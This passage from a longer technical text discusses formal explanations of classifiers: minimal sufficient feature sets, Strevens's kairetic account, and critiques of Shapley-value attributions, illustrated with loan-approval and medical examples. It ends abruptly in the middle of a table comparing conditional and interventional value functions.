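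The order also matters in practice. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) used four orders to explain a small network's classifications of traffic signs. One order left an average of 737 pixels in the explanation, and the other three left between 352 and 357. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires already knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

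### Three reasons for excluding irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva give three reasons for requiring explanations to be irreducible. The first is Occam's razor. A sufficient set that contains an irrelevant feature also contains a smaller sufficient set without it, so we have no reason to prefer the larger one. The second is that, without this requirement, one could report all the features every time. The third is that an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction.

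When one sufficient set contains another, Occam's razor favors the smaller one. Its implication is less clear when neither contains the other. Boumazouza and colleagues describe a classifier with three features in which the first feature is sufficient alone and the other two are sufficient together. Both sets are minimal, but only the single-feature set has the smallest possible number of features. If the razor means that we should prefer the fewest features, it excludes the second and third features, although the definition counts them as relevant. If it only means that we should drop superfluous features from a given set, it gives no reason to choose one set over the other.

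The argument about reporting all the features shows that explanations need some restriction, but not which one. We could instead restrict them to necessary features, or to features that change the output when altered alone. At (1, 1) in the OR model, either restriction leaves nothing to report, whereas the standard definition makes both features relevant.

The third reason is the most persuasive, but it holds only while the features of some minimal sufficient set stay fixed. For an applicant to the second lender with a high income and no guarantor, the guarantor field is irrelevant because a high income is enough for approval whatever that field contains. But if the applicant's income falls, approval depends entirely on whether there is a guarantor. The guarantor field therefore matters for judging how secure the approval is, even though it can be ignored when explaining why the lender approved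 the loan.

A relevant feature can also vary freely when we hold some minimal sufficient set fixed. At (1, 1), for example, the guarantor field is relevant, yet it can take any value without changing the output as long as income stays high. An irrelevant feature can vary freely whichever minimal sufficient set we hold fixed. This is a good reason to leave it out of an explanation of this output, but it may still affect the output when other features change.

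### Strevens's kairetic account

Michael Strevens's kairetic account of explanation uses a similar procedure for events in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, it starts with the causal influences on an event, as fundamental physics describes them. One then assembles premises that causally entail the event, meaning that they entail it logically and that the derivation follows the causal influences from cause to effect.

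The next step is to remove every premise the entailment does not need, or to replace it with a weaker one that is still sufficient. For example, a full physical description of a window breaking includes many details that affect only how the glass shatters. To explain why the window broke at all, we can drop those details and still derive that it broke. The remaining factors are the ones that made a difference.

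Weakening a premise can remove irrelevant detail that the deletion algorithm leaves in place. Suppose the first lender's threshold for high income is £40,000 and its model takes the exact income as an input. For an applicant who earns £60,000 and has no past default, the minimal sufficient set fixes income at exactly £60,000. The deletion algorithm can only keep this value or drop it. Strevens's procedure would weaken it to "at least £40,000", so the applicant would learn more about what the decision depended on.

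Weakening needs a limit, however. For the second lender, we could weaken "the applicant has a high income" to "the applicant has a high income or a guarantor". For any model, the weakest premise that guarantees approval is "the applicant is someone the model approves", which explains nothing. Strevens therefore requires the causal processes that a premise covers to be cohesive, meaning roughly that they are physically similar. A rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, but through very different processes, so "a rock or a sonic boom" is not an acceptable premise.

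Minimal sufficient sets don't need a cohesion requirement because each one fixes features at their actual values and never joins alternatives with "or". A method that widened those values into ranges or lists of alternatives would need a similar requirement. For a loan model, it is unclear what could replace physics as the standard of closeness, since physics doesn't determine how close having a guarantor is to having a high income.

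The causal requirement adds two things, the first of which is direction. The length of a tower's shadow and the position of the sun are together sufficient for the tower's height, and neither is sufficient alone, so logical minimality allows us to explain the height by the shadow. Strevens's account does not, because the derivation runs from effect to cause. This problem rarely arises for a model's output, since the inputs always come before it.

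Causal entailment also takes into account the process the program actually followed. Suppose the second lender's program checks income first and stops if it is high. For an applicant with both a high income and a guarantor, {guarantor} is still a minimal sufficient set, although the program never read that field. Philosophers call this preemption. Causal entailment excludes the guarantor because the derivation has to follow the steps the program took.

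Strevens also allows scientists to take part of a causal story for granted, which he calls putting it into a framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of treating a component of a system as a black box and presupposing its behavior. An attribution that takes the model's function as given resembles such an explanation. It can answer a question about inputs and outputs well, but it does not explain how the program reached the output.

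### Hexed salt and birth control pills again

We can test minimal sufficiency on the two classic counterexamples to Hempel's model. The analysis below is our own application of the definitions and does not come from the literature on formal explanations.

We can describe the hexed salt with three inputs: whether the sample is table salt, whether someone hexed it, and whether someone put it in water. The output is 1 if the sample dissolves, and we assume that only salt dissolves. The only minimal sufficient set for the hexed salt in water is {salt, water}. The set excludes the hex because the function also covers unhexed salt, which dissolves in water too. Hempel's conditions did not require this comparison with the wider law that salt dissolves in water.

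Removing a dummy feature from a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient. Suppose S is sufficient and contains a dummy feature i, and let z be any input that agrees with x on the rest of S. Resetting feature i in z to its value in x doesn't change the output, because i is a dummy feature. The reset input agrees with x on all of S, so its output is f(x). Therefore f(z) = f(x), and S is sufficient without i.

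The birth control pills are a harder case. The output is 1 if a person does not become pregnant, and we assume for now that the pills never fail. The rule is then "male or takes the pills", which is the OR model. John Jones, the man who takes the pills, is at (1, 1), so his minimal sufficient sets are {male} and {pills}. The pills therefore count as relevant, just as a guarantor does for an applicant with a high income. Most people would accept the guarantor as a reason for the approval but not the pills as a reason why Jones is not pregnant. No criterion that depends only on the function can distinguish the two cases, because their functions are identical.

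Now suppose that the pills sometimes fail in women, so taking them no longer guarantees that a person won't become pregnant. {Male} is then the only minimal sufficient set, and the pills are irrelevant, which matches intuition. But the criterion excludes the pills because they sometimes fail, whereas Jones's pills are irrelevant because he is a man, and would be even if they never failed in women. The result also depends on which inputs we include. If we add an input for whether a packet of pills is effective, and Jones's packet is, then {pills, effective packet} becomes a second minimal sufficient set and the pills are relevant again.

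With a probability threshold, {pills} and {male} are tied again. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 per cent of women who take the pills avoid pregnancy, compared with 20 per cent of those who do not. Suppose also that half of the population is male and half of each sex takes the pills. Then 99 per cent of people who take the pills do not become pregnant, compared with 79.5 per cent of the whole population. If we require only 95 per cent, the default in Anchors, then {pills} and {male} are both sufficient, and both are minimal because removing the only feature in either set lowers the figure to 79.5 per cent.

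The threshold helps in the case of a woman who takes the pills and does not become pregnant. The pills are the obvious explanation, but under the strict criterion she has no sufficient set, because even her full description leaves a small chance of pregnancy. A 95 per cent threshold allows {pills} as the correct explanation for her, but it also gives the wrong explanation for Jones.

### Weaker guarantees

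A sufficient set of features must guarantee the decision for every combination of values of the other features, including combinations that never occur in practice. Suppose a form asks for both monthly and annual income, and the model approves an applicant if and only if both are high. For real applicants, a high value for either guarantees approval, because annual income is twelve times monthly income. But a sufficient set for an approval must include both, because the definition also covers an impossible applicant with a high monthly income and a low annual one.

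Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a version that checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. Over a sample of real applicants, either income figure would be enough. Checking a sample is also fast, but the resulting minimal sufficient sets can include dummy features. If shoe size had tracked income perfectly among the first lender's 400 past applicants, large shoes and a clean record would have been a minimal sufficient set over those records. The proof that these sets exclude dummy features fails here because it relies on a person with a low income and large shoes, and the records would contain no such person.

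For image classifiers, researchers usually limit the guarantee to small changes. For example, Boumazouza and colleagues let each pixel of a handwritten digit vary by at most 0.05. They classify a set of pixels as irrelevant if all of them can vary by that much together without changing the prediction. Blacking out one of these pixels could still change it.

The deletion algorithm is reliable only if adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, and this can fail when a threshold replaces certainty. Suppose a model approves applicants whose answers to two yes-or-no questions match. Of 100 past applicants, 30 answered yes to both, 66 answered no to both, and 4 gave different answers, 2 in each direction. Take an applicant who answered yes to both, and call a set of answers sufficient if the model approves at least 95 per cent of the past applicants who share them. Both answers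 together guarantee approval. Either answer alone gives 30 out of 32, or 93.75 per cent, so the algorithm cannot drop either one and reports both. But the empty set is also sufficient, because the model approves 96 per cent of all past applicants.

Thresholds can also make the calculation harder. One counterexample is enough to refute a strict guarantee, whereas checking a threshold requires counting or estimating how many inputs keep the output. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) study models that add up a separate function of each feature and compare the total with a cut-off. When each feature has a short fixed list of possible values, they show that a strict guarantee can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the same models, calculating the exact share of inputs that keep the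 output is #P-complete, and computer scientists believe that #P-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution.

### The cost of checking

Checking a strict guarantee is easy for these additive models because each feature contributes separately. One fixes the features in S, gives every other feature its least favourable value, and checks whether the total stays on the same side of the cut-off. The smallest sufficient set can also be found in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues show that when features can take any real value, both tasks stay easy if each feature's function is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, but become coNP-hard if it is a neural network or a set of boosted trees. All known algorithms for coNP-hard problems take exponential time in the worst case.

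Ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles are not additive, and Bassan and colleagues report that computing explanations for them is at least NP-hard. Létoffé and colleagues note that polynomial-time algorithms can find one minimal sufficient set in several other families of models.

For neural networks, researchers run each check with a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that the output cannot change or to find an input that changes it. Running time also grows with the number of checks. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) reports that the running time of VeriX, a tool that makes one check per feature, rose steeply as image size increased from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels.

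*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a method that saves time by shrinking the network so that any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. A set that is minimal for the smaller network may still contain features that are unnecessary for the original, so the method gradually enlarges the network until the set is minimal for both.

Boumazouza and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the predicted class's lead, the whole group can vary at once without changing the prediction. This accounts for pixels that are critical only in combination. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the method reduced the 784 pixels to an average of 122 in 5.6 seconds. A final stage with an exact verifier reduced the average to 114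 and brought the total time to 34 seconds. VeriX+, an earlier method, took 57 seconds and kept 160. Both final sets are minimal, so minimal sets for the same images can differ this much in size. The new method produced smaller final sets than VeriX+ on three of the four networks in the main comparison and larger ones on the fourth.

Some of the largest networks explained in this way are those of De Palma and colleagues. The table shows their averages for CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each.

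| Network | Non-linear units | Parameters | Largest change per pixel | Pixels kept | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 100 | 157,000 | 2/255 | 204 | 14 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | 24,600 | 218,000 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 hours |
| Seven-layer convolutional | 230,000 | 17.2 million | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 hours |

The averages cover 100, 10 and 3 images, and the larger networks were also tested against larger changes, so the rows do not isolate the effect of network size. On the two convolutional networks, the verifier had 60 seconds for each check and never found an input that changed the prediction. Every pixel in those explanations was kept because the verifier ran out of time, so the sets are sufficient but not known to be minimal.

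When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, De Palma and colleagues propose letting that pixel vary in later checks instead of fixing it. This gives the verifier more inputs to search, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the largest network, the time fell to 1.8 hours per photograph, and the verifier found counterexamples for an average of 467 of the 733 pixels in the explanation. The researchers consider these pixels the more important part of the explanation.

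However, a counterexample of this kind does not prove that the pixel is necessary to the explanation. De Palma and colleagues give the example of a small network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data. The standard procedure finds that inputs 6, 7 and 9 are sufficient. Their new procedure returns inputs 6, 7, 8 and 9, and classes input 8 among the more important ones because the verifier found a counterexample for it. But the verifier found that counterexample while input 7 could also vary. When input 7 is fixed, as it is in the final explanation, input 8 is superfluous.

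## Shapley values of features that cannot change the decision

A minimal sufficient set lists features that fix an output, but it does not show their relative importance. SHAP gives every feature a number, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among its participants. When applied to a model's output, this formula can assign a large value to a feature that cannot change the decision and zero to the feature that determines it.

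### The formula and its axioms

Let N be the set of all n features and v the value function. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the amount by which the value changes when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution over all orders.

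In every example below, all combinations of inputs are equally likely, so the inputs are independent and the disagreement about correlated inputs does not arise. The value v(S) is the model's average output over all inputs that agree with x on the features in S. It equals the model's overall average when S is empty and f(x) when S contains every feature.

For a given value function, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

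- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), which here is the output minus the average output.
- **Symmetry.** Two features get the same score if they make the same contribution to every set that contains neither.
- **Dummy.** A feature gets 0 if adding it never changes the value of any set.
- **Additivity.** The scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores.

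The dummy axiom guarantees a Shapley value of 0 only to a feature that never changes the value of a set of known features when added to it. This condition is too demanding to cover every irrelevant feature. Shoe size meets it in the first lender's model, because the output doesn't depend on shoe size for any applicant. When all inputs are yes-or-no, only features that never affect the output meet it. To see why, suppose that adding feature i never changes the value. When all the other features are known, flipping i must leave the output unchanged. Now let one other feature, j, be unknown, so that the value is the average of two cases. Flipping i can't change this average, and it makes no difference in the case where j has its actual value, so it makes no difference in the other case either. Repeating the argument with more unknown features covers every possible input.

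The axiom therefore does not cover a feature that affects the output for some applicants but is irrelevant to this one. Its score may or may not be 0, depending on the averages.

### A model with four rows

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide how many extra documents to request from each applicant. The lender requests one from every existing customer, four from new customers with low incomes, and none from new customers with high incomes.

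| Existing customer | High income | Documents requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose an applicant is an existing customer with a high income. Being an existing customer is sufficient for the output of 1, and this feature alone forms the only minimal sufficient set. Income is irrelevant because changing it cannot change the output while the applicant remains a customer.

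The average output is (1 + 1 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 1.5. If we know only that the applicant is an existing customer, the average is 1. If we know only that income is high, it is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. There are two orders in which to add the features:

| Order | Contribution of existing customer | Contribution of high income |
|---|---|---|
| Customer status first | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Income first | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 |
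| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −0.5 |

The scores reproduce the output, because 1.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1. But they assign the entire difference between 1.5 and 1 to the irrelevant feature and 0 to the feature that determines the output.

This model belongs to a family that Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) describe in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. Let the output be a whenever feature 1 is present, b when only feature 2 is present, and c when neither is. At (1, 1) the scores are

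φ₁ = a/2 − 3b/8 − c/8 and φ₂ = (b − c)/8.

The first score is 0 if and only if a = (3b + c)/4, but the ranking can be misleading even when this equation doesn't hold. If we keep a = 1 and b = 0, income gets the larger score in absolute value for any c above 2. In Létoffé and colleagues' version, the output is 1 when feature 1 is present and otherwise 1.5 or −0.5, and the scores are 0 and 0.25.

The formulas also show that an existing customer's scores depend on how the lender treats new customers. If the lender stopped asking low-earning new customers for documents, c would fall from 4 to 0. The lender would treat existing customers as before, but their score for being an existing customer would rise from 0 to 0.5 and their score for income would go to 0.

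### The OR model

The numbers 4, 0 and 1 might seem to be the source of the trouble, but it also arises when the only outputs are 0 and 1. In the OR model, the lender approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, so the average output is 3/4. Take an applicant with a high income and no guarantor. Knowing the income raises the average to 1, while knowing only that there is no guarantor lowers it to 1/2. The scores are

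- income: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8
- guarantor: ½ × (1/2 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −1/8.

The Shapley values add up correctly, since 3/4 + 3/8 − 1/8 = 1. The ranking is also right, but the guarantor field has a nonzero score even though it is irrelevant to this approval.

For an applicant with both a high income and a guarantor, each feature gets 1/8. Both are relevant, so the scores agree with the formal definition. The scores also have the same difficulty as the definition with John Jones, the man who takes birth control pills. His sex and his pills each get 1/8 as explanations of why he is not pregnant.

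Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that a feature's nonzero score comes entirely from sets that leave the output open. Once a set is sufficient, adding another feature contributes 0 because the output is already fixed. The missing guarantor's score of −1/8 comes entirely from the order in which the guarantor field comes first, when income is still unknown. Such contributions have no effect on the minimal sufficient sets, which depend only on which sets fix the output.

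### How often the scores and relevance disagree

In the same paper, Huang and Marques-Silva examined all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output, each at all 16 inputs. For each of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, they computed the exact Shapley values and determined which features were relevant. They counted four kinds of failure, comparing scores by absolute value.

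| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Share of all functions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| At one input, a relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% |

These percentages overstate how often a single decision is affected, because a function counts if it fails at even one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in 105,184 combinations of function and input, or 10 per cent of the total. In more than 1,500 combinations, every irrelevant feature outscored every relevant one. In one of these, three features were each necessary for an output of 1 and each scored 0.12, while the irrelevant fourth feature scored −0.17, which is larger in absolute value.

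Most of the 65,536 functions are unlike any model that people would train, so Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 3.1 to 59.4 per cent of the possible inputs, depending on the dataset, and the share exceeded 50 per cent for three of the six datasets. No relevant feature scored exactly 0 in these models.

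Their later paper examines two decision trees published by other researchers. One diagnoses meningitis from nine features, such as the patient's age, neck stiffness and vomiting. The other comes from a machine-learning textbook and classifies fruit as ripe or unripe from six features. Huang and Marques-Silva checked every possible input and found that an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (19.7 per cent) for the first tree and 82 of 486 (about 17 per cent) for the second. Decision diagrams built from five further datasets had the same problem in 11.5 to 33.3 per cent of the cases tested.

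In one case from the meningitis tree, the patient is older than five and has no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). The patient's age and either the answer about vomiting or the type of area where the patient lives are sufficient to determine the output. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −0.143, about three times as large in absolute value as those of vomiting and area, which are 0.045 each. For two other patients, the type of area belongs to a minimal sufficient set but has a Shapley value of exactly 0.

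All these rates treat every combination of symptoms as equally likely, which is unrealistic for patients. They also count a small difference in scores the same as a large one. They show that the disagreement occurs in ordinary models, but not how often a doctor using such a tree would encounter it.

Exhaustive search is impossible for functions with many features, because the number of functions grows too quickly. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore prove that every kind of failure can occur in larger models. One of their constructions uses a feature to switch between a strict rule and a lenient one. Suppose a lender requires a high income and a clean record from new customers, but only a high income from existing ones. An existing customer with a low income and a past default would be rejected under either rule, so being an existing customer is irrelevant to the rejection. The Shapley values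 are −0.417 for income, −0.042 for the default and 0.083 for being an existing customer.

The same construction works for any larger number of features, but it does not show that the failure is common. The proof covers roughly the square root of the total number of functions. With four features, that is about 250, far fewer than the 65,320 that the search found.

A further problem is that the SHAP software usually estimates Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. Huang and Marques-Silva found that, on the six datasets, its estimates ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5 per cent of 3,200 inputs.

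### Explaining a departure from the average

A defender of Shapley values can reply that these comparisons use the wrong standard. By the efficiency axiom, the scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output. For the existing customer with a high income, they explain why the model requests 0.5 fewer documents than average, while minimal sufficient sets explain why it requests one document. These are different facts, so they should not be expected always to have the same explanation.

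Income helps to explain the first fact. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant should expect the model to request 1.5 documents. If they learn that the applicant's income is high, they should expect 0.5, and a shift that large is informative about how the model behaves. This is an example of van Fraassen's point that a new contrast, here with the average applicant, changes what counts as relevant.

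On this view, many of the irrelevant features with nonzero scores can naturally be read as influences that other features outweighed. For the approved applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the score of −1/8 reflects a disadvantage that the high income overcame. Similarly, in the tree for the patient without petechiae, the presence of petechiae guarantees the output that this patient received, so their absence made that output less likely. The rejected applicant had the advantage of being an existing customer, but it was not enough. An applicant might well want to know about such advantages and disadvantages, which a minimal sufficient set leaves out.

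The score of 0 for being an existing customer is harder to defend. This feature shifts the average by −0.5 when it comes first and by 0.5 when it comes second, so the two effects cancel out. Its score is then the same as that of shoe size, which has no effect at all. Few people who see a 0 beside a feature will read it as the average of the feature's shifts in expectations, although a defender can say that it is correct as such. Someone who wanted to change the lender's request would also have to change this feature.

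Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that Shapley values and formal relevance may measure different things. They reply that they can see no meaning the scores could have that would not mislead people. But the scores measure an average shift in expectations, and they need not mislead someone who has been told this. Their stronger point is about what advocates of the method have promised. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced an early version in 2010 and wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. If "the prediction" means one particular output, the claim is false, as the example of the missing guarantor shows. It is true only of features that have no influence on any prediction.

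Another objection is that the critique's results might depend on defining relevance by sets from which no feature can be dropped, instead of by sets with the fewest features. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that any feature irrelevant under the first definition is also irrelevant under the second, because no feature can be dropped from a set with the fewest features. The second definition can also classify other features as irrelevant.

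Another objection is that some versions of SHAP use a fixed reference input instead of an average. Huang and Marques-Silva report even more failures in their first experiments with such versions, but they give no figures. In the OR model, the result depends on the reference. For the applicant with a high income and no guarantor, a reference applicant with neither gives scores of 1 for income and 0 for guarantor, which match formal relevance. A reference applicant with a guarantor and a low income gives 0.5 for income and −0.5 for guarantor.

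Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that one counterexample is enough, since a sound theory has none. But a counterexample refutes only the claim it contradicts. The four-row model refutes the claim that Shapley values rank features by their importance in fixing the output, but not Shapley's theorem or the claim that the scores divide up the difference between the output and its average.

In 2023, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected Huang and Marques-Silva's paper with the general proofs. The computer-science magazine *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of their related paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

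### Scoring whether the output stays the same

In more recent work, Létoffé and colleagues, from the same group, attribute the problem to the value function rather than Shapley's formula. They treat an input as similar to the one being explained if the model gives both the same output or, for numerical outputs, if the two outputs are within a chosen margin of each other. One can then replace the output with 1 for similar inputs and 0 for all others, and compute Shapley values as before.

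This corrects the scores for the four-row model. The new function is 1 for existing customers and 0 for new ones, since neither 0 nor 4 equals 1. Its average is 0.5, so being an existing customer gets a score of 0.5 and income gets 0. This correction is especially appropriate when the outputs are codes for categories. If 0, 1 and 4 stood for three types of loan, their average would be meaningless, and renumbering the types would change the original scores. The new scores explain why the output is 1, relative to how often the model gives that output.

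The repair has no effect on an approval in the OR model. The model already outputs 1 for approvals and 0 for rejections, so the applicant with a high income and no guarantor still gets scores of 3/8 and −1/8. The repair therefore removes one source of misleading scores, the size of the model's outputs for other inputs, but not a second source, the averaging over sets of features that do not determine the output.

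### Scores built from sufficient sets

To remove the second source, Létoffé and colleagues propose a value function based on the logical definition of a sufficient set. The simplest such function is w(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the output and w(S) = 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value is then the share of all feature orderings in which adding that feature makes the set sufficient.

| Model and input | Standard scores | Scores for "output is 1" | Scores from sufficient sets |
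|---|---|---|---|
| Four-row model: existing customer, high income | 0, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| OR model: high income, no guarantor | 0.375, −0.125 | 0.375, −0.125 | 1, 0 |
| OR model: high income, guarantor | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With this value function, a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. Suppose i is irrelevant and S ∪ {i} is sufficient. Then S ∪ {i} contains a minimal sufficient set, which cannot include i and so lies within S. S is therefore already sufficient, so adding i never changes w. Conversely, if i belongs to a minimal sufficient set, adding i to the rest of that set raises w from 0 to 1. Adding a feature never lowers w, so no negative contribution can cancel this increase. In the four-row model, being an existing customer scored 0 because its contributions cancelled.

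The new scores satisfy the four axioms with w in place of v, but two of the axioms now have different consequences. Efficiency makes the scores add up to 1 for every output of every non-constant model, so their sum no longer reproduces the output. Since none of the scores is negative, they also cannot show that a feature counted against the output, such as the missing guarantor in the applicant's case.

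With w, scores are no longer additive across models. With the standard value function, one can score each tree in a forest separately and average the results to get the scores for the whole forest. For a counterexample with w, consider two models with a single feature, f = x₁ and g = 1 − x₁, at x₁ = 1. The feature is sufficient for each output, so it scores 1 in both models. But f + g is always 1, so the feature scores 0 in the combined model. The standard scores for f and g are 1/2 and −1/2, which add up to 0, the standard score for f + g.

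In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva had suggested a simpler alternative, which scores each feature by how often it appears across all the minimal sufficient sets, with more weight for smaller sets. Irrelevant features again score 0. The two approaches can still give different scores. In the earlier function of four features, the minimal sufficient sets at (0, 0, 1, 1) are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. The standard scores are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0, so the irrelevant feature 3 scores higher than the relevant feature 4. Shapley values computed from w are 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6. Splitting the credit equally between the minimal sufficient sets, and then equally among each set's members, gives 1/4, 1/2, 0 and 1/4. Both alternatives identify the same relevant features and rank them the same way, but requiring scores to respect relevance does not determine whether feature 2 should get 1/2 or 2/3.

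### What the replacements cost

Even the standard formula takes a lot of computation. With 20 features, each score is a sum over 524,288 sets, and each set needs its own average. But the standard scores can be computed exactly in polynomial time for some types of model, such as a class of logical circuits that includes yes-or-no decision trees.

For the same class of circuits, however, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time method exists. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that any score that is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant must be hard to compute for some of these circuits, because computing it would also show whether the feature is relevant. Decision trees are an exception, since their relevant features are easy to find.

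In the additive models with a cut-off that Bassan and colleagues studied, computing the scores is harder than finding a smallest sufficient set. Suppose a lender gives points for each favourable answer and approves applicants who reach a certain total. For an applicant whose answers are all favourable, a set of answers is sufficient exactly when its points reach that total. A smallest sufficient set is easy to find by taking the answers worth the most points until they reach the total. But computing the scores from w is the same problem as measuring the power of voters who have different numbers of votes. Létoffé and colleagues note that this problem is #P-complete, though faster methods exist when the points are small whole numbers.

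Listing the minimal sufficient sets can be even worse. If an applicant meets all 20 conditions and 10 are enough, there are 184,756 such sets. In this case, the Shapley values from w can be computed without the list, because the conditions are interchangeable and so each scores 1/20.

One can also estimate the scores from w by drawing random orders of the features and finding the feature in each order that completes a sufficient set. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so binary search needs only about ten checks per order for 1,000 features. For a large neural network, though, each check may take a verifier too long. Sampling can also give a relevant feature an estimate of 0, because a feature may belong to a minimal sufficient set but never complete a sufficient set in the sampled orders.

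## Relevance to the model and relevance to the world

The Shapley values in the last section were all calculated for independent inputs. In real data, inputs are correlated, so a feature can carry information about an outcome even if the model never uses it. A model may also need a feature that carries no information about the outcome on its own. A score that correctly shows whether the model's output depends on a feature can therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether the feature is informative about what the model predicts.

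### Five definitions of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues define five ways a feature can be irrelevant. In the table, Xⱼ is the feature, X₋ⱼ is all the other features, and Y is the outcome.

| Kind | Feature j is irrelevant if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the model's output never depends on it | f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for all x, for some function g |
| Marginal | it carries no information about Y on its own | P(Y given Xⱼ) = P(Y) |
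| Conditional | it adds no information once the other features are known | P(Y given X) = P(Y given X₋ⱼ) |
| Risk-based | the best model of a chosen type predicts equally well without it | lowest expected error is the same with and without Xⱼ |
| Causal | setting it to another value leaves the distribution of Y unchanged | P(Y given do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y given do(Xⱼ = b)) for all a and b |

The notation do(Xⱼ = a) means setting the feature to a, rather than observing that it has this value. A functionally irrelevant feature is a dummy feature. Raskutti and colleagues also define a local version, in which the output does not depend on the feature anywhere near the input. If a lender's income threshold is £40,000, income is locally irrelevant at £60,000 but not functionally irrelevant.

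Only the functional definition concerns the model alone. The others depend on how the features and Y are distributed or caused. Y can be either the real outcome, such as whether an applicant repays, or the model's output.

Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide when Y is exactly f(X) and no feature can be worked out from the others, given some technical conditions on f and the data. This is easy to show when the features are binary and every combination of values occurs. If the output is independent of feature j when the other features are held fixed, f must return the same output for both values of j. This is true for every setting of the other features, so j is a dummy feature. Conversely, a dummy feature adds no information about the output. So when Y is the model's own output, the two definitions differ mainly when features are redundant. Raskutti and colleagues give the example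 of a model that averages two features that are always equal. Neither feature adds information once the other is known, but the function uses both.

The results for the other pairs also come with conditions:

- Conditional and risk-based irrelevance coincide if the chosen type of model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and the measure of error rewards getting them exactly right. Suppose X₁ lies between −1 and 1, X₂ is its square, and Y equals X₂. Anyone who knows X₁ can work out Y, so X₂ adds no information. A linear model still needs X₂, because it cannot square X₁.
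- Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if someone assigns the feature's values at random. Nobody assigns barometer readings at random, so they can predict storms without causing them.
- If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but not the other way round. Suppose Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Either coin alone carries no information about Y, but together they determine it.

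The causal definition can miss a feature that affects Y, because it averages over the other features, and effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If someone sets the first coin to heads and the second stays random, the chance that Y is 1 is still a half. The first coin is therefore causally irrelevant by this definition, even though turning it over always changes Y. Raskutti and colleagues class features of this kind as causally relevant in their simulations, which is more consistent with intuition than with their own definition.

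The choice of definition affects which features researchers would follow up. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, to tell two types of tumour apart using 300 molecular measurements of 461 samples. Integrated Gradients gave high importance to a protein, beta-catenin, because the predicted probability changes sharply with its level. Knockoffs, a method that tests for conditional relevance, did not find that beta-catenin added information to the other measurements. They did rank one microRNA highly, although the model's predictions hardly varied with it. A biologist looking for a marker that adds information would choose the microRNA, and an engineer checking what the forest responds to would look at beta-catenin.

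### A feature that the model never reads

Suppose again that a form asks for both monthly and annual income, but the lender's model uses only the monthly figure. Let x₁ be 1 if monthly income is high and x₂ be 1 if annual income is high. The two are always equal, and half of all applicants have a high income. The model is f = x₁. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to compare two value functions.

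The conditional value function averages the output over applicants who share the known features. The interventional one sets the known features to their actual values and draws the rest from the whole population, whatever the known values are. For an applicant with a high income, at (1, 1), they give these results:

| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
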